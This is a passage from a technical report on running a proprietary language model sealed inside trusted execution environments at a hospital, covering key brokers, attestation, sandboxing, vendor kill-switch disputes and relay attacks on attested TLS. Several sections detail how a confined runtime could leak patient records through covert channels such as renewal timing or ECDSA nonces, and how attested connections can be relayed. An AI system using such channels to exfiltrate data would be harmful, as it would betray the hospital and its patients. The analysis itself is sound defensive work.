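The relay is a program that the hospital runs between the guest image and the broker. It checks the format of each message and supplies the random value itself, which is Lampson's masking again. The guest image could still send a signal by choosing when it asks to renew. If the relay passes on eight distinguishable times, each renewal carries three bits. A relay that sends every renewal exactly on the hour removes that choice of timing.

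The developer can send renewals through a relay as signed statements that the model may run until a certain date. The hospital can read a renewal but can't change it without invalidating the signature. Renewals don't have to contain any secrets. Only the weights key has to stay hidden from the hospital, and it needs to be sent only once, at launch.

One-time activation goes further because the guest image receives the key before it accepts any requests, when it has no patient data to leak. After a restart, this holds only if the image has saved nothing from its previous run. Lampson required a confined program to have no memory between uses, and the hospital could follow his rule by giving the image a fresh copy of its disk at every start.

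Fewer renewals also leave the developer with less control. If it learns that a machine's attestation key has been stolen, it can refuse the next renewal, which stops the machine within an hour if renewals are hourly or within a week if they are weekly. After a one-time activation, the developer can't stop the machine remotely. A daily renewal through a relay seems a fair compromise for a hospital, since the relay removes most of the channel and the developer waits at most a day for the machine to stop.

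### Cutting off the runtime inside the TEE

The hospital could also let the inference runtime see the records but cut it off from the outside. *Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) does this with an untrusted program, called the module, in an enclave of SGX, Intel's TEE for single programs. Ryoan is a sandbox, a program that runs another program and controls everything that program can reach. Users check Ryoan's measurement and trust Ryoan and the hardware, but they don't have to trust the module.

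The module starts normally and may use files and the network, because it has not yet received any secret data. It then signals that it is ready. Ryoan gives it one request and from then on blocks its calls to the operating system, so the module can write only to temporary files in protected memory. Ryoan pads or cuts the output to a length that depends only on the length of the input. After the output is sent, Ryoan restores the module's memory to its state before the request, so the module cannot carry one person's data into the next request.

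Restoring the memory is much faster than starting again. In one test, a virus scanner needed 24 seconds to load its data but only about an eighth of a second to check an email. The difference would be far greater for a language model with hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

The module can still leak a little information through its running time. If Ryoan rounds every running time up to one of eight fixed lengths, the module can signal three bits per request. A module with access to random numbers could leak a different part of a record each time somebody submits it, and eventually the whole record. Hunt and colleagues say a single fixed running time would close this channel, but their prototype did not include one. They also did not address leaks through hardware, such as traces in the processor's cache.

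Ryoan slowed four test applications by between 27% for image recognition and 419% for a health-risk calculation. The health calculation was so simple that the sandbox's own work took most of the time. A language model does a lot of calculation per request, so its slowdown might be closer to 27%. However, these tests ran on a laptop, partly with emulated hardware, and none involved a language model on a GPU.

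The hospital would mainly need the part of Ryoan that blocks the network. Ryoan also uses padding and fixed running times to keep information from the machine's operator, who Hunt and colleagues assumed might help the module steal the data. Here the hospital is both the operator and the data owner, so it is entitled to know anything it could learn from the length and timing of a discharge letter.

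Edgeless Systems, a German security company, has sold a similar design for language models. In version 1.4 of its Continuum service, the inference code runs in a modified gVisor, a sandbox from Google, inside a confidential virtual machine. The code can communicate only with the GPU and a small program called the encryption proxy. As NVIDIA explains in a post about the product, the proxy decrypts each request, passes it to the sandbox and encrypts the answer for the user.

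Edgeless Systems argues that reviewing the inference code would be impractical because it is complex and changes often. If that code ran in a sandbox, the hospital's experts could instead inspect the sandbox and the proxy, which should change less often. The developer might prefer this too, since it could keep model-specific code secret.

The hospital would be relying on the sandbox to have no security flaws. The runtime needs the GPU, so a flaw in the GPU driver might let it bypass gVisor. Continuum also ran open models in Microsoft's cloud, so it did not have to hide weights from its users. Edgeless Systems now sells a service called Privatemode. The company's sales page, *AI model protection*, still describes the sandbox under the Continuum name, so a buyer should ask whether the current product works the same way.

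For sealed deployment, the guest image would need two separate parts: a small program that contacts the key broker but never receives patient data, and a runtime that receives patient data but has no route to the network. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires everything with access to readable weights or prompts to run inside the attested boundary. This keeps the hospital's host out, but the hospital also needs the two parts separated inside the boundary, and it would have to ask the developer for that.

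### Unplugging the server

The hospital could also disconnect the server from all outside networks, since inference doesn't need a connection. NVIDIA's *Which speech recognition models work within a private VPC* states that the company's speech containers make no outbound calls during inference and can run disconnected after the initial deployment, but it doesn't describe them as sealed.

Launching a sealed model without a connection takes more preparation. NVIDIA advises disconnected sites to store the GPU's reference values in advance. Stored values become outdated, so the verifier might accept a chip whose certificate the vendor has since revoked. Staff would bring in updates on a disk, which should then stay in the building because it could carry data out.

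A time limit is hard to enforce on a disconnected machine. The guest image normally gets the date from the host, and the hospital can set the host's clock back. Counting requests instead would require storage that the hospital can't restore from an earlier copy. A developer that agrees to let the model run disconnected should probably assume that the hospital can keep using it after the contract ends, and rely on the courts to prevent that.

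### Where to put the key broker

A disconnected server needs a key broker on site, but the model owner wants to control the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the owner can't be sure its weights are secret if someone else controls the broker and only software policies protect it. A hospital that ran such a broker could extract the key and decrypt the weights on its own disks.

Running the broker on the developer's own premises avoids this problem but requires a connection at launch. The developer could bring its broker online for an agreed half-hour while the hospital opens its firewall. But if the server restarted unexpectedly at night, the doctors would have no model until somebody at the developer responded.

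Pattern Labs and Anthropic's objection applies to brokers that only software protects, so a local broker could still run in a TEE on the hospital's server. Some TEEs have no secure permanent storage. For these, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe keeping the TEE on all the time and storing the key in its encrypted memory. A power cut would erase the key, and the developer would have to supply it again. Running the broker in a TEE also adds little protection against a recipient willing to fit an interposer.

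A hardware security module, a separate tamper-resistant device for storing keys, is a stronger option. Fortanix (2026) announced in October that its platform can run fully air-gapped, with no outside connection, and can protect frontier developers' proprietary models at such sites. Its key manager is certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 3, a US government standard that requires protection against physical tampering. Jaiswal says that the recipient's operators can neither access nor influence this device, and that it releases keys automatically, with no way to override it.

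These claims come from the seller, and the announcement cites no independent test of the air-gapped version. The certification covers the protection of keys inside the device, but not whether the device releases them only to the right software. On a disconnected site the device has to check attestations like any other broker, so a recipient who can forge an attestation gets the key without tampering with the device. The recipient could also try as many times as it liked, because the developer would not see the logs until someone carried them out of the site.

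The device should also accept a new release policy only with the developer's signature. If the hospital's administrators can change the policy themselves, they can approve their own image and obtain the key, however well the device resists tampering. A local broker lets the hospital disconnect completely, which protects patient records from the developer better than any inspection of messages.

### When the model can use the web

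Disconnecting the server also stops the model from using the web, which the hospital might want it to do. For instance, a model that drafts discharge letters could look up the latest warnings about a drug. But each search can contain patient details. A 100-character query holds about three times as much data as the random value in a renewal, and 20 such queries could carry the whole 2,000-byte record.

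Such a leak can happen even if the developer is honest. The model might include a patient's name in a query because it seems relevant to the search, or because of a hidden instruction in a referral letter. The search company would receive the data either way. Even an honest runtime would not prevent this, because the hospital has asked it to send the query.

Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, offers a sandbox for AI agents. The sandbox routes outbound connections through a proxy on the host and blocks any destination the user has not allowed. The hospital could do the same, but a permitted website would still receive whatever the model typed into its search box. A local copy of the drug database would avoid this problem for most lookups.

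If the model needs the live web, the hospital's own application should make the request. The model would return its query as text, and the application would check it for names and other patient details before sending it. If the guest image opened the connection itself, encryption would hide the query from the hospital's firewall, just as it hides the messages to the key broker.

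## What does the recipient take on trust from the hardware vendor?

A firewall limits what the developer's software can send out, but the hospital also depends on the makers of the chips that software runs on. The hospital owns the server, keeps it in its own building and employs the people who run it, but its processors hold secrets the hospital can't read and send the key broker reports on the server's software. If a report doesn't match the developer's policy, the hospital can't run the model.

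Programmers and civil-liberties groups argued about this more than twenty years ago, when the industry planned to put similar hardware into ordinary PCs.

### The dispute over trusted computing

In *Trusted Computing*, a paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Schoen (2003) examined plans by Microsoft and the Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, for new PCs. The PCs would close a program's memory even to the operating system, much as a TEE does today. They would also protect the path from keyboard to screen, tie encrypted files to one program on one machine, and attest to remote parties which software was running. Schoen thought all of these features could improve security, but he objected to how attestation worked.

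Schoen's argument starts with websites, which normally can't be sure what software a visitor uses. Some banks at the time required Microsoft's browser, and customers with other browsers set them to identify themselves as Microsoft's. With attestation, the bank could detect the substitution and refuse the customer. A software company could likewise block rival products that worked with its own. Computer owners could decline to give an attestation, but Schoen expected the services they depended on to press them hard to give one.

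John Gilmore, a co-founder of the EFF, urged the industry to separate features that protect owners against third parties from those that protect third parties against owners. In a message quoted in *TCPA/Palladium user interst vs third party interest*, he predicted that well-informed consumers would accept the first kind and reject the second.

Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override* proposes a compromise. The security chip in a trusted computing PC stores measurements of the software in registers and signs them on request. An owner override would let an owner who is physically at the machine make the chip sign values of the owner's choice instead. A virus could not do this. An early version of the idea, Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002), points out that the planned hardware already had to distinguish a person's physical action from a software command. Attestation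 would therefore still expose changes the owner didn't know about, but the owner could hide deliberate ones.

An override would defeat sealed deployment. The hospital could start its own guest image, one that copies the weights to a disk, and have the chip sign the measurement of the approved image instead. The broker would not detect the swap. Schoen wrote that the override would disappoint developers who want to trust remote computers without trusting their owners, and he considered the loss worthwhile.

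Wagner (2003), in *Difference between TCPA-Hardware and a smart card*, distinguished attestation schemes by who knows the attestation key. If the owner generates and knows the key, the attestation can convince only the owner and people who trust the owner. The hospital could use such a key to check that an intruder had not replaced the software on its server. The developer would learn nothing from the attestation, because the hospital could sign anything with the key.

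### The case against an override

Critics replied that an attestation is useful to others only if the owner can't falsify it. AARG!Anonymous (2002), in *Challenge to David Wagner on TCPA*, compared it to the warranty seal on a consumer device. An intact seal helps the customer get a free repair because it proves that the customer hasn't tampered with the inside, but it would prove nothing if customers could bypass it. A blog post, *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), compared the override to fixing the limitations of cryptographic certificates by letting anyone forge them. It also objected that Schoen assumed companies would offer the same services without attestation, when some services might exist only because of it.

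An owner can therefore gain from being unable to lie. Finney (2007), in *remote-attestation is not required*, gives the example of online banking. If customers can override their security, a dishonest one can make a payment and then claim that an attacker tricked them into using the override. Removing the override reduces this fraud, and honest customers may benefit from the lower costs. The hospital gains more directly, because a developer that can't believe the attestation has little reason to send the weights.

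Schoen (2003) himself described a further problem with the override in *Difference between TCPA-Hardware and a smart card*, a message to a cryptography mailing list. He imagined an attacker who has broken into a customer's PC and placed a second computer between it and the bank. The attacker uses the override on the second computer to sign a clean report, and the bank accepts the report because it comes with a genuine manufacturer's certificate. To prevent this, the bank would have to know in advance which chip belongs to the customer, since the manufacturer's signature would no longer be enough. A company's IT manager could keep a list of the chips in the company's own machines, but strangers would find it much harder to know which chip belongs to whom. Schoen also reported that no vendor had shown much interest in the override.

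In the hospital's case, the critics have the better argument about falsified attestations. The hospital is choosing a service that depends on the developer's confidence, and it can use an open-weight model instead if it dislikes the terms. Schoen's warning about lock-in is harder to dismiss, because once the hospital has built its discharge system around one model, the developer could change the release policy to accept only a business partner's servers.

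*Owner Override* (Bechtold, 2003) suggests a legal rule for this problem, under which service providers would receive truthful attestations but could refuse a machine only for security reasons. Bechtold concedes that a company might disguise a commercial motive as a security concern. The hospital could still put the rule into its contract, with a list of acceptable grounds for refusal and an independent expert to settle disputes.

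A commenter on Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing*, a post that supported Schoen's proposal, asked why anyone needed the industry's cooperation. The commenter was thinking of mod chips, which game console owners install to get around the maker's restrictions. The interposer attacks and the theft of EPYC Milan's root secret have since given owners of some servers an unofficial override.

### Firmware that the hospital cannot check

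Schoen also worried that an owner can't easily verify that security hardware follows its published specification, a problem an override would not address. He considered this especially serious for cryptographic chips, because they handle secrets and could leak them through undetectable channels, for example inside the attestation.

AMD's processors show how such a leak could work. They sign attestations with ECDSA, a standard signature scheme in which the chip picks a fresh secret random number, k, for every signature. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The first is calculated from k, and the second is:

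s = (h + r × d) ÷ k

Here h is the hash of the attestation, d is the chip's private key, and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime number. Anyone who knows d can rearrange the equation and recover k:

k = (h + r × d) ÷ s

A malicious chip could encrypt part of a patient record and use the result as k. The hospital could not tell the signature from any other. In AMD's version, k has 384 bits, so each attestation could carry about 48 bytes, 50% more than the random value in a renewal message. The hospital's relay could choose the challenge but could not replace the signature with another valid one.

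This follows from the mathematics of the scheme and is not evidence that AMD's chips do it. To use this channel, the maker would have to keep a copy of the private key, plant firmware that can read the records, and receive the attestations. One-time activation would close the channel too, if the chip has kept nothing from an earlier session.

The hospital already trusts the chips in every other computer it owns, and those chips also run closed firmware, but sealing makes suspicious behaviour harder to notice. On an ordinary server, the hospital's engineers can inspect the memory, replace the drivers and run monitoring tools beside the model. On the sealed server, they can observe little except network traffic, power use and the model's answers.

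### What the vendor can stop

Sealing also makes the hospital depend on the vendor to keep vouching for the chips after the hospital has paid for them. The table shows how several vendor decisions would affect the sealed model and an open-weight model that the hospital runs on the same server without attestation.

| Vendor's decision | Sealed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke a chip's certificate | Stops at the next check, if the verifier follows the revocation | Keeps running |
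| Declare the firmware out of date | Stops at the next check, unless the developer accepts the old version | Keeps running |
| Stop supplying certificates or reference values | Runs as long as the developer accepts stored copies | Keeps running |
| Disable the chip remotely, if it had such a function | Stops | Stops |

The first three powers come with attestation, and the vendor needs them for legitimate reasons. If thieves have copied a chip's key, revoking the chip's certificate protects every developer that would otherwise trust it. But if the vendor mistakenly revoked the certificate for the hospital's chip, doctors would still lose the model at the next renewal or restart, even though nothing was wrong with the server.

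The developer can soften the effect of a revocation, since its policy determines how the broker responds to the vendor's verdict. A contract could give the hospital thirty days to resolve a revocation that doesn't involve a known theft. Because its weights would be at some risk during that month, the developer would probably want to charge more or supply a less valuable model.

### China and the H20

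The issue in the fourth row of the table became an international dispute in July 2025. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a GPU designed to comply with US export restrictions. Citing unnamed American AI experts, the regulator alleged that NVIDIA had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips, and demanded an explanation and supporting documents. According to Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025), the regulator relied on China's laws on network security, data security and personal information.

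NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors through which anyone could access or control them remotely. A longer reply that followed, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that chips should not have such functions, because attackers could find and use them. Its main example is the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. NVIDIA distinguishes a hidden switch in hardware from optional software that customers control, such as tools for monitoring performance.

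The public record does not settle the matter. The regulator's statement relied on anonymous experts and on an American bill that would require tracking, which is not evidence of what the H20 contains. Outsiders can't fully verify NVIDIA's denial because they can't fully inspect the firmware. China also had reasons unrelated to security to pressure NVIDIA, since it was in a trade dispute with the United States, which had allowed H20 sales to resume only about two weeks earlier.

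The suspicion had consequences even though there was no public proof. In August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national-security work.

A vendor could stop the hospital's sealed model by revoking a certificate, which requires no access to the chip. The hospital therefore faces this risk even if NVIDIA's denial of backdoors and kill switches is accurate.

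### Location checks on exported chips

The American bill that China's regulator mentioned, the Chip Security Act, has since come close to becoming law. Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced it in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

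Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the act that a House committee approved in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism on exported chips that reliably shows whether somebody has diverted them illegally. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits where the chips are installed. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

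A chip could also report its position over the network. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) describes this as the hardest option to evade and says that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, found it the cheapest as well. One way to build it is to send the chip a random challenge from a server at a known place and time the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at roughly 200,000 kilometres per second, so the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

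distance ≤ 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. The method also depends on the chip's signing key staying secret, because a thief who copied the key could answer from anywhere.

The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment, so his account is unconfirmed.

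NVIDIA's later actions are better evidence. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for monitoring GPUs, and confirmed to Reuters that it could be used to identify which country they were in. Eastland reports that on 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require its "neocloud" customers (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the software, which can track chips for US government audits. This tracking is not secret and is not a kill switch, but it differs from the optional, customer-controlled software that NVIDIA defended in 2025.

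The announcement would not cover a hospital that runs its own server, but the act might if the hospital is abroad. The hospital's location is hardly secret, so the greater inconvenience would be another compulsory connection through its firewall. A disconnected server could not provide that connection, so a hospital with one would need the government to accept inspections instead.

The act would only locate chips. Infobae reports that Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, which would require operators to have a licence for advanced processors and each processor to verify its licence before connecting. If Congress passed it in that form, whoever controlled the licences might be able to stop an open-weight model as well as a sealed one.

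### A hospital in Munich

AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American companies, which matters to a European hospital that wants digital sovereignty, the ability to run its systems without depending on a foreign government's goodwill. Confidential computing offers some of this. If a US court ordered an American company operating the server to hand over patient records, the company could hand over only encrypted memory, as long as the hardware works as promised.

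The same government also has influence over the chip makers. The Standard notes that US law gives the Commerce Department broad authority to block or allow exports of advanced chips without asking Congress. It is less clear whether an order could make a vendor revoke certificates for chips it has already sold, or sign altered firmware for a particular customer. Both acts are technically possible, but neither the H20 dispute nor the Chip Security Act shows that a government has ordered either.

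With a sealed model, the Munich hospital can hold the keys to its records, but the developer still controls the key to the weights and the chip maker still certifies the hardware. The hospital could therefore protect its patients' privacy very well and still have no assurance that the model would keep running through a diplomatic crisis. A seller could answer that European customers can run their own verifier, store their own keys and keep the whole system on their premises, but this works well only if the customer owns everything inside the TEE.

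### Which side the vendor favours

The vendor sells to both the hospital and the developer, so it has a commercial reason to treat both fairly. In the H20 dispute, Chinese authorities discouraged purchases because of an allegation alone, which suggests that a proven betrayal would be costly. Large sums are involved, since NVIDIA still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026. It has told investors, however, to expect no revenue from China.

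However, some customers matter more to the vendor than others. A hospital might buy eight GPUs, while a large developer or its cloud provider buys hundreds of thousands. If the two disagreed over a suspicious attestation, the vendor would have more to lose by offending the developer. Governments can influence the vendor more than either customer. NVIDIA belonged to the association that opposed the tracking requirements in March 2026, but by the end of November NVIDIA was itself imposing tracking on some foreign customers, while Congress was investigating its export compliance.

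The hospital can check the vendor in one way the developer can't, because it controls the building and the network. Firmware that stole patient records would have to send them over that network, which the hospital can disconnect. But the vendor can withdraw a certificate openly, without anything leaving the hospital. The hospital's best protection against that is to keep an open-weight model ready on the same server, even if it writes worse discharge letters.

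## Does mutual attestation settle both concerns?

An open-weight model in reserve helps the hospital if the sealed model stops working, but it doesn't prevent the sealed runtime from leaking patient records or the hospital from copying the weights. To solve both problems, companies that sell confidential computing propose that each side check the protected environment for itself before handing over its secret. They call this mutual attestation, but the term has more than one meaning.

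### Three arrangements with the same name

Mutual attestation most often means that both parties verify the same TEE. In Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025), the model's provider checks that the TEE is genuine before releasing the decryption key, and the user checks that the TEE runs the approved model and inference code before sending any data. Red Hat credits this definition to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, although their paper makes the data owner's check optional.

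The term can also mean that the TEE and the key broker verify each other. The TEE sends its attestation, and the broker proves its identity, normally with a certificate. *Trustworthy Enrollment of Secure Credentials* (Novak, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, requires both ends of such a connection to authenticate themselves. Otherwise an intruder on the hospital's network could pose as the broker and supply the key to a doctored set of weights. This check protects the hospital against impostors, but it doesn't show what the developer's own software does with patient records.

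In another arrangement, each party runs its own TEE and the TEEs attest to each other. Van Lare (2026), writing on behalf of the confidential-computing company Anjuna, recommends a version of this in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*. Each TEE must pass attestation separately to receive a shared secret, which the TEEs then use to recognise each other. The hospital could run its records application in one TEE and the developer's model in another, but it would gain little because it already controls the machine that runs the application. The arrangement is more useful between the confidential virtual machine and a key broker running in its own TEE, as it might at a disconnected site.

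Mutual attestation addresses both the weights and the records only when both parties verify the same TEE. A careful design would also have the broker prove its identity.

### The exchange at the hospital

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) describes a detailed protocol of this kind, designed for a public cloud, that the hospital and the developer could adapt. Suppose both have compiled the guest image from the same source and got the same measurement, and that the image contains a hash of the approved weights. The exchange could then run as follows.

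| Message | Check before the next step |
|---|---|
| 1. The virtual machine connects to the key broker and asks for the weights key. | The virtual machine checks the broker's certificate. |
| 2. The broker sends a random challenge. | None. |
| 3. The virtual machine returns its CPU and GPU attestations and a temporary public key. | The broker applies its key-release rule, confirms that the chip is the hospital's registered one, and checks that the attestation covers this challenge and this public key. |
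| 4. The broker signs the weights key, encrypts it to the public key and sends it. | The virtual machine checks the signature, decrypts the weights and compares their hash with the one in the image. |
| 5. The hospital's application connects to the virtual machine and sends its own challenge. | None. |
| 6. The virtual machine returns a new attestation for this connection. | The hospital's verifier compares the measurement with its own build, and checks the firmware versions and the identity of the chip. |
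| 7. The application sends a patient record. | The virtual machine checks that the request comes from the hospital's application. |
| 8. The virtual machine returns a draft discharge letter. | A doctor reads the draft before signing it. |

The developer releases its secret at step 4 and the hospital releases its own at step 7. Each attestation has to belong to the connection on which it arrives. Li and colleagues ensure this by having the virtual machine calculate a 64-byte hash, which the chip then signs as part of the attestation:

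d = SHA-512(protocol, challenge, public key, session, role, workload, boot-log hash)

The party that sent the challenge recalculates the hash from the values it saw on its own connection. The check fails for an old attestation, which has a different challenge, and for one made for another server's connection, which has a different public key. The role field records whether the attestation was for the hospital or the developer, so nobody can reuse the hospital's attestation to get the weights key from the broker. Each party also signs the hash with a credential for its role, so the virtual machine can refuse weights keys from the hospital and patient records from the developer.

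The two sides decide independently. Neither has to see the other's logs, and the virtual machine doesn't combine their decisions into a joint approval. If the hospital's check fails at step 6, its application withholds the record, but the weights are already on the machine. The developer therefore takes the first risk. This order benefits the hospital because it can close the connection to the broker before any patient data arrive.

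The hospital could repeat steps 5 and 6 every day, but it would learn less each time than it might expect. *Vordr* (Koirala, Vuong and colleagues, 2026) notes that attestation of confidential virtual machines primarily guarantees their state at boot.

### Why the proof might run in both directions

Jaiswal, writing for Fortanix, claims that "the proof runs in both directions". The protected boundary alone can't justify that claim, because it doesn't stop the runtime inside from sending data out. There is a better argument for the claim, however.

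The hospital and the developer each worry about what the same program will do. Suppose they have both read its source code and compiled it into matching builds. The developer then knows that the program sends the weights only to the GPU, and the hospital knows that it returns each letter to the application that supplied the record and keeps no copy. The chip will sign the same measurement of the program for either of them.

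Neither the hospital nor the developer has to believe the other's promises, because adding a line to the code changes the measurement. If the hospital adds one that copies the weights, the broker withholds the key, and if the developer adds one that copies the records, the hospital withholds the data.

Jaiswal is also right that a design that addresses only one side's distrust moves the risk to the other side. A sealed model whose runtime the hospital is not allowed to examine fails that standard, even if the hospital receives a valid attestation every morning.

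### Six conditions

The argument depends on six conditions. The table shows what can leak at the hospital if one of them fails while the others hold.

| Condition | If it fails, can the weights leak? | If it fails, can patient records leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can use an attestation key outside its chip | Yes. The thief can forge evidence and collect the weights key. | Only if the thief can also place a false machine between the hospital's application and its server. |
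| Both sides have examined the code in the image | Yes, if the developer accepted somebody else's code without reading it. | Yes. The approved program may store or send records. |
| No usable covert channel leads out of the TEE | Yes, if the hospital can learn secrets from timing or power use. | Yes, as fast as the channel allows. |
| Nobody attacks the hardware physically | Yes. | Only if the attacker is somebody other than the hospital. |
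| The key broker follows the agreed policy | Yes, if it gives the key to unapproved software. | No, provided the hospital still makes its own check. |
| Each connection ends at the machine that the evidence describes | Yes. The weights key may go to another machine. | Yes. The record may go to another machine. |

The developer depends mainly on the hardware and the broker, while the hospital depends mainly on the code and the network. The hospital is in the better position because it can take many of the precautions itself. It can audit the code if the developer allows it, replace the random values in renewal messages, or unplug the server. The developer can run the broker itself, but it cannot inspect the vendor's key storage or guard the hospital's server room.

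If all six conditions hold, the two parties no longer have to trust each other, only the hardware vendor and a program they have both examined. This is an improvement because the vendor has less to gain from the weights or the records than the two parties have, and the code is open to inspection. But ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, still advises anyone who handles highly sensitive data to consider whether the whole hardware and software supply chain is trustworthy, even with confidential computing.

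Mutual attestation protects the developer only if nobody physically attacks the server. If the processors resisted interposers, the developer could rely on the vendor for that protection. But memory-bus attacks like the one by Chuang and colleagues can defeat current processors, so the developer has to trust the hospital not to open the server. Mutual attestation can therefore remove most of the hospital's need to trust the developer, but the developer must still trust the hospital when the server is on its premises.

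Two problems remain even if every condition holds. The model may give bad advice, because attestation identifies the weights but doesn't test their quality. The hospital may also train its own model on thousands of letters written by the sealed model and roughly copy its skills. Li and colleagues explicitly say their system isn't meant to prevent this kind of copying. A contract or a limit on the number of requests would have to address it.

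### Relayed and diverted connections

Recent work by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and several groups of co-authors casts doubt on the condition that each connection ends at the machine described in the evidence. They studied attested TLS. TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, begins with a handshake in which the client and server agree on keys, and attested TLS adds attestation evidence to this process.

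*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) describes a diversion attack. An ordinary web server proves its name with a certificate. Some attested TLS protocols send attestation evidence in place of the certificate, so the client learns which software the server runs but not which server it is. An attacker can redirect the connection to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE. If someone has compromised one of those machines, every client that accepts such evidence is at risk.

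In a separate study, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) examined relay attacks, in which the client accepts evidence from one machine while it is connected to another. They report the results in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, an IETF draft that summarises a peer-reviewed paper. They started from a design that already prevented diversion and tested seven ways of binding evidence to a connection during the handshake, using ProVerif, a tool that searches mathematical models of protocols for attacks. None of the seven prevented a relay. Four used a single value: the client's TLS random number, a separate random number for attestation, a value derived early in the handshake, or the server's public key. The other three combined these values.

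The attack works in four steps:

1. The client connects to the attacker's machine and asks for evidence.
2. The attacker passes the request to a genuine TEE.
3. The TEE returns valid evidence that contains its temporary public key.
4. The attacker, who has obtained the matching private key, completes the handshake and reads everything the client sends.

The fourth step depends on the demanding assumption that the server's private key, which is supposed to stay inside the TEE, stays secret. Sardar (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, says that all the bindings fail when that key leaks, and argues that attestation with this weakness adds little security to ordinary TLS. A defender might object that an attacker who can steal the key has already won. The objection has some force, but an attacker can get the key without breaking into the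 TEE if a faulty random number generator makes it predictable. Sardar and colleagues point out that some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. They add that this does not show that anyone has broken a particular attested TLS system.

The affected systems include Contrast from Edgeless Systems, Meta's AI service, Cocos AI and a project of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. CVEFeed's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks via extracted ephemeral TLS* lists Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as vulnerable on AMD and Intel hardware. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's design without using formal methods and had not found the relay attack.

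Cocos AI acknowledged the problem in February 2026, and the Consortium archived its project in July. Privasys, another supplier, moved two of its software libraries to a different method in September. Edgeless Systems published a warning in July, but Sardar and colleagues' September draft still lists Contrast and Meta's service as vulnerable.

The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.3 for BadRAM. Sardar and colleagues conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores only weakly support this, because TEE.fail, a physical attack outside the vendors' threat models, has no score.

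### Binding the evidence to the right key

Van Lare explains that evidence created during the handshake cannot include anything derived from the session key that will encrypt the data, because that key does not exist yet. Sardar recommends attesting after the handshake instead, so that the evidence can cover a value that only the two ends of that connection can calculate.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) takes a different approach, called TLSLatch. For each connection, the server picks a secret number y and sends the client a public value, Y = gʸ. TLSLatch puts this hash in the evidence:

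b = H(server role, group, Y)

Here "group" identifies the mathematical setting of the key exchange. The client calculates b from the Y it received and rejects the evidence if the two hashes differ. This ties the evidence to one connection without changing the server's software. But Y is public, and Sardar and colleagues argue that a binding cannot prevent relays unless it includes a secret shared by both ends. An attacker who obtained the secret y could still relay the evidence, but y serves only one connection, so it is worth less to a thief than a key the server reuses.

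The hash in Li and colleagues' protocol also contains a challenge and the server's public key, but no shared secret. This stops an attacker who only forwards evidence to a different server, and the team's checks rejected all 18 altered versions of the bound data. If the server's private key leaked, a relay attack would presumably work against this protocol too, although Sardar and colleagues did not test it.

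### Which of these attacks reach the hospital

The hospital's application and the sealed model can sit in the same building, even on the same cable. An attacker would need to control the hospital's internal network and get through its firewall to divert a patient record to another data centre. The hospital should still check the chip's identity at step 6, but diversion is a much smaller risk here than for a customer who reaches a TEE over the internet. If an outside firm operates the server, the hospital loses most of that advantage.

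The connection to the key broker does cross the internet, and there the developer is at risk. If the broker accepts any genuine chip running the approved image, a dishonest recipient could forward the request to a server anywhere in the world whose protections somebody has already broken. The weakest machine would then put every customer's copy of the weights at risk. Accepting only chips on a registered list confines this risk to the machines on the list.

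That could be enough in a public cloud. Sakurai argues that diversion is a threat only if it leads to a machine where physical attacks are feasible, and proposes certificates showing that a machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation. At the hospital, however, physical attacks are feasible even on the correct machine, so the developer can still lose the weights after confirming that the key went there.

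Sardar and colleagues modelled servers that attest to clients, and they make no claims about other configurations. The hospital's virtual machine opens the connection to the broker and attests as the client, so their results on relays do not automatically apply. The main weakness would probably be the same, because whoever holds the temporary private key can decrypt the broker's reply at step 4.

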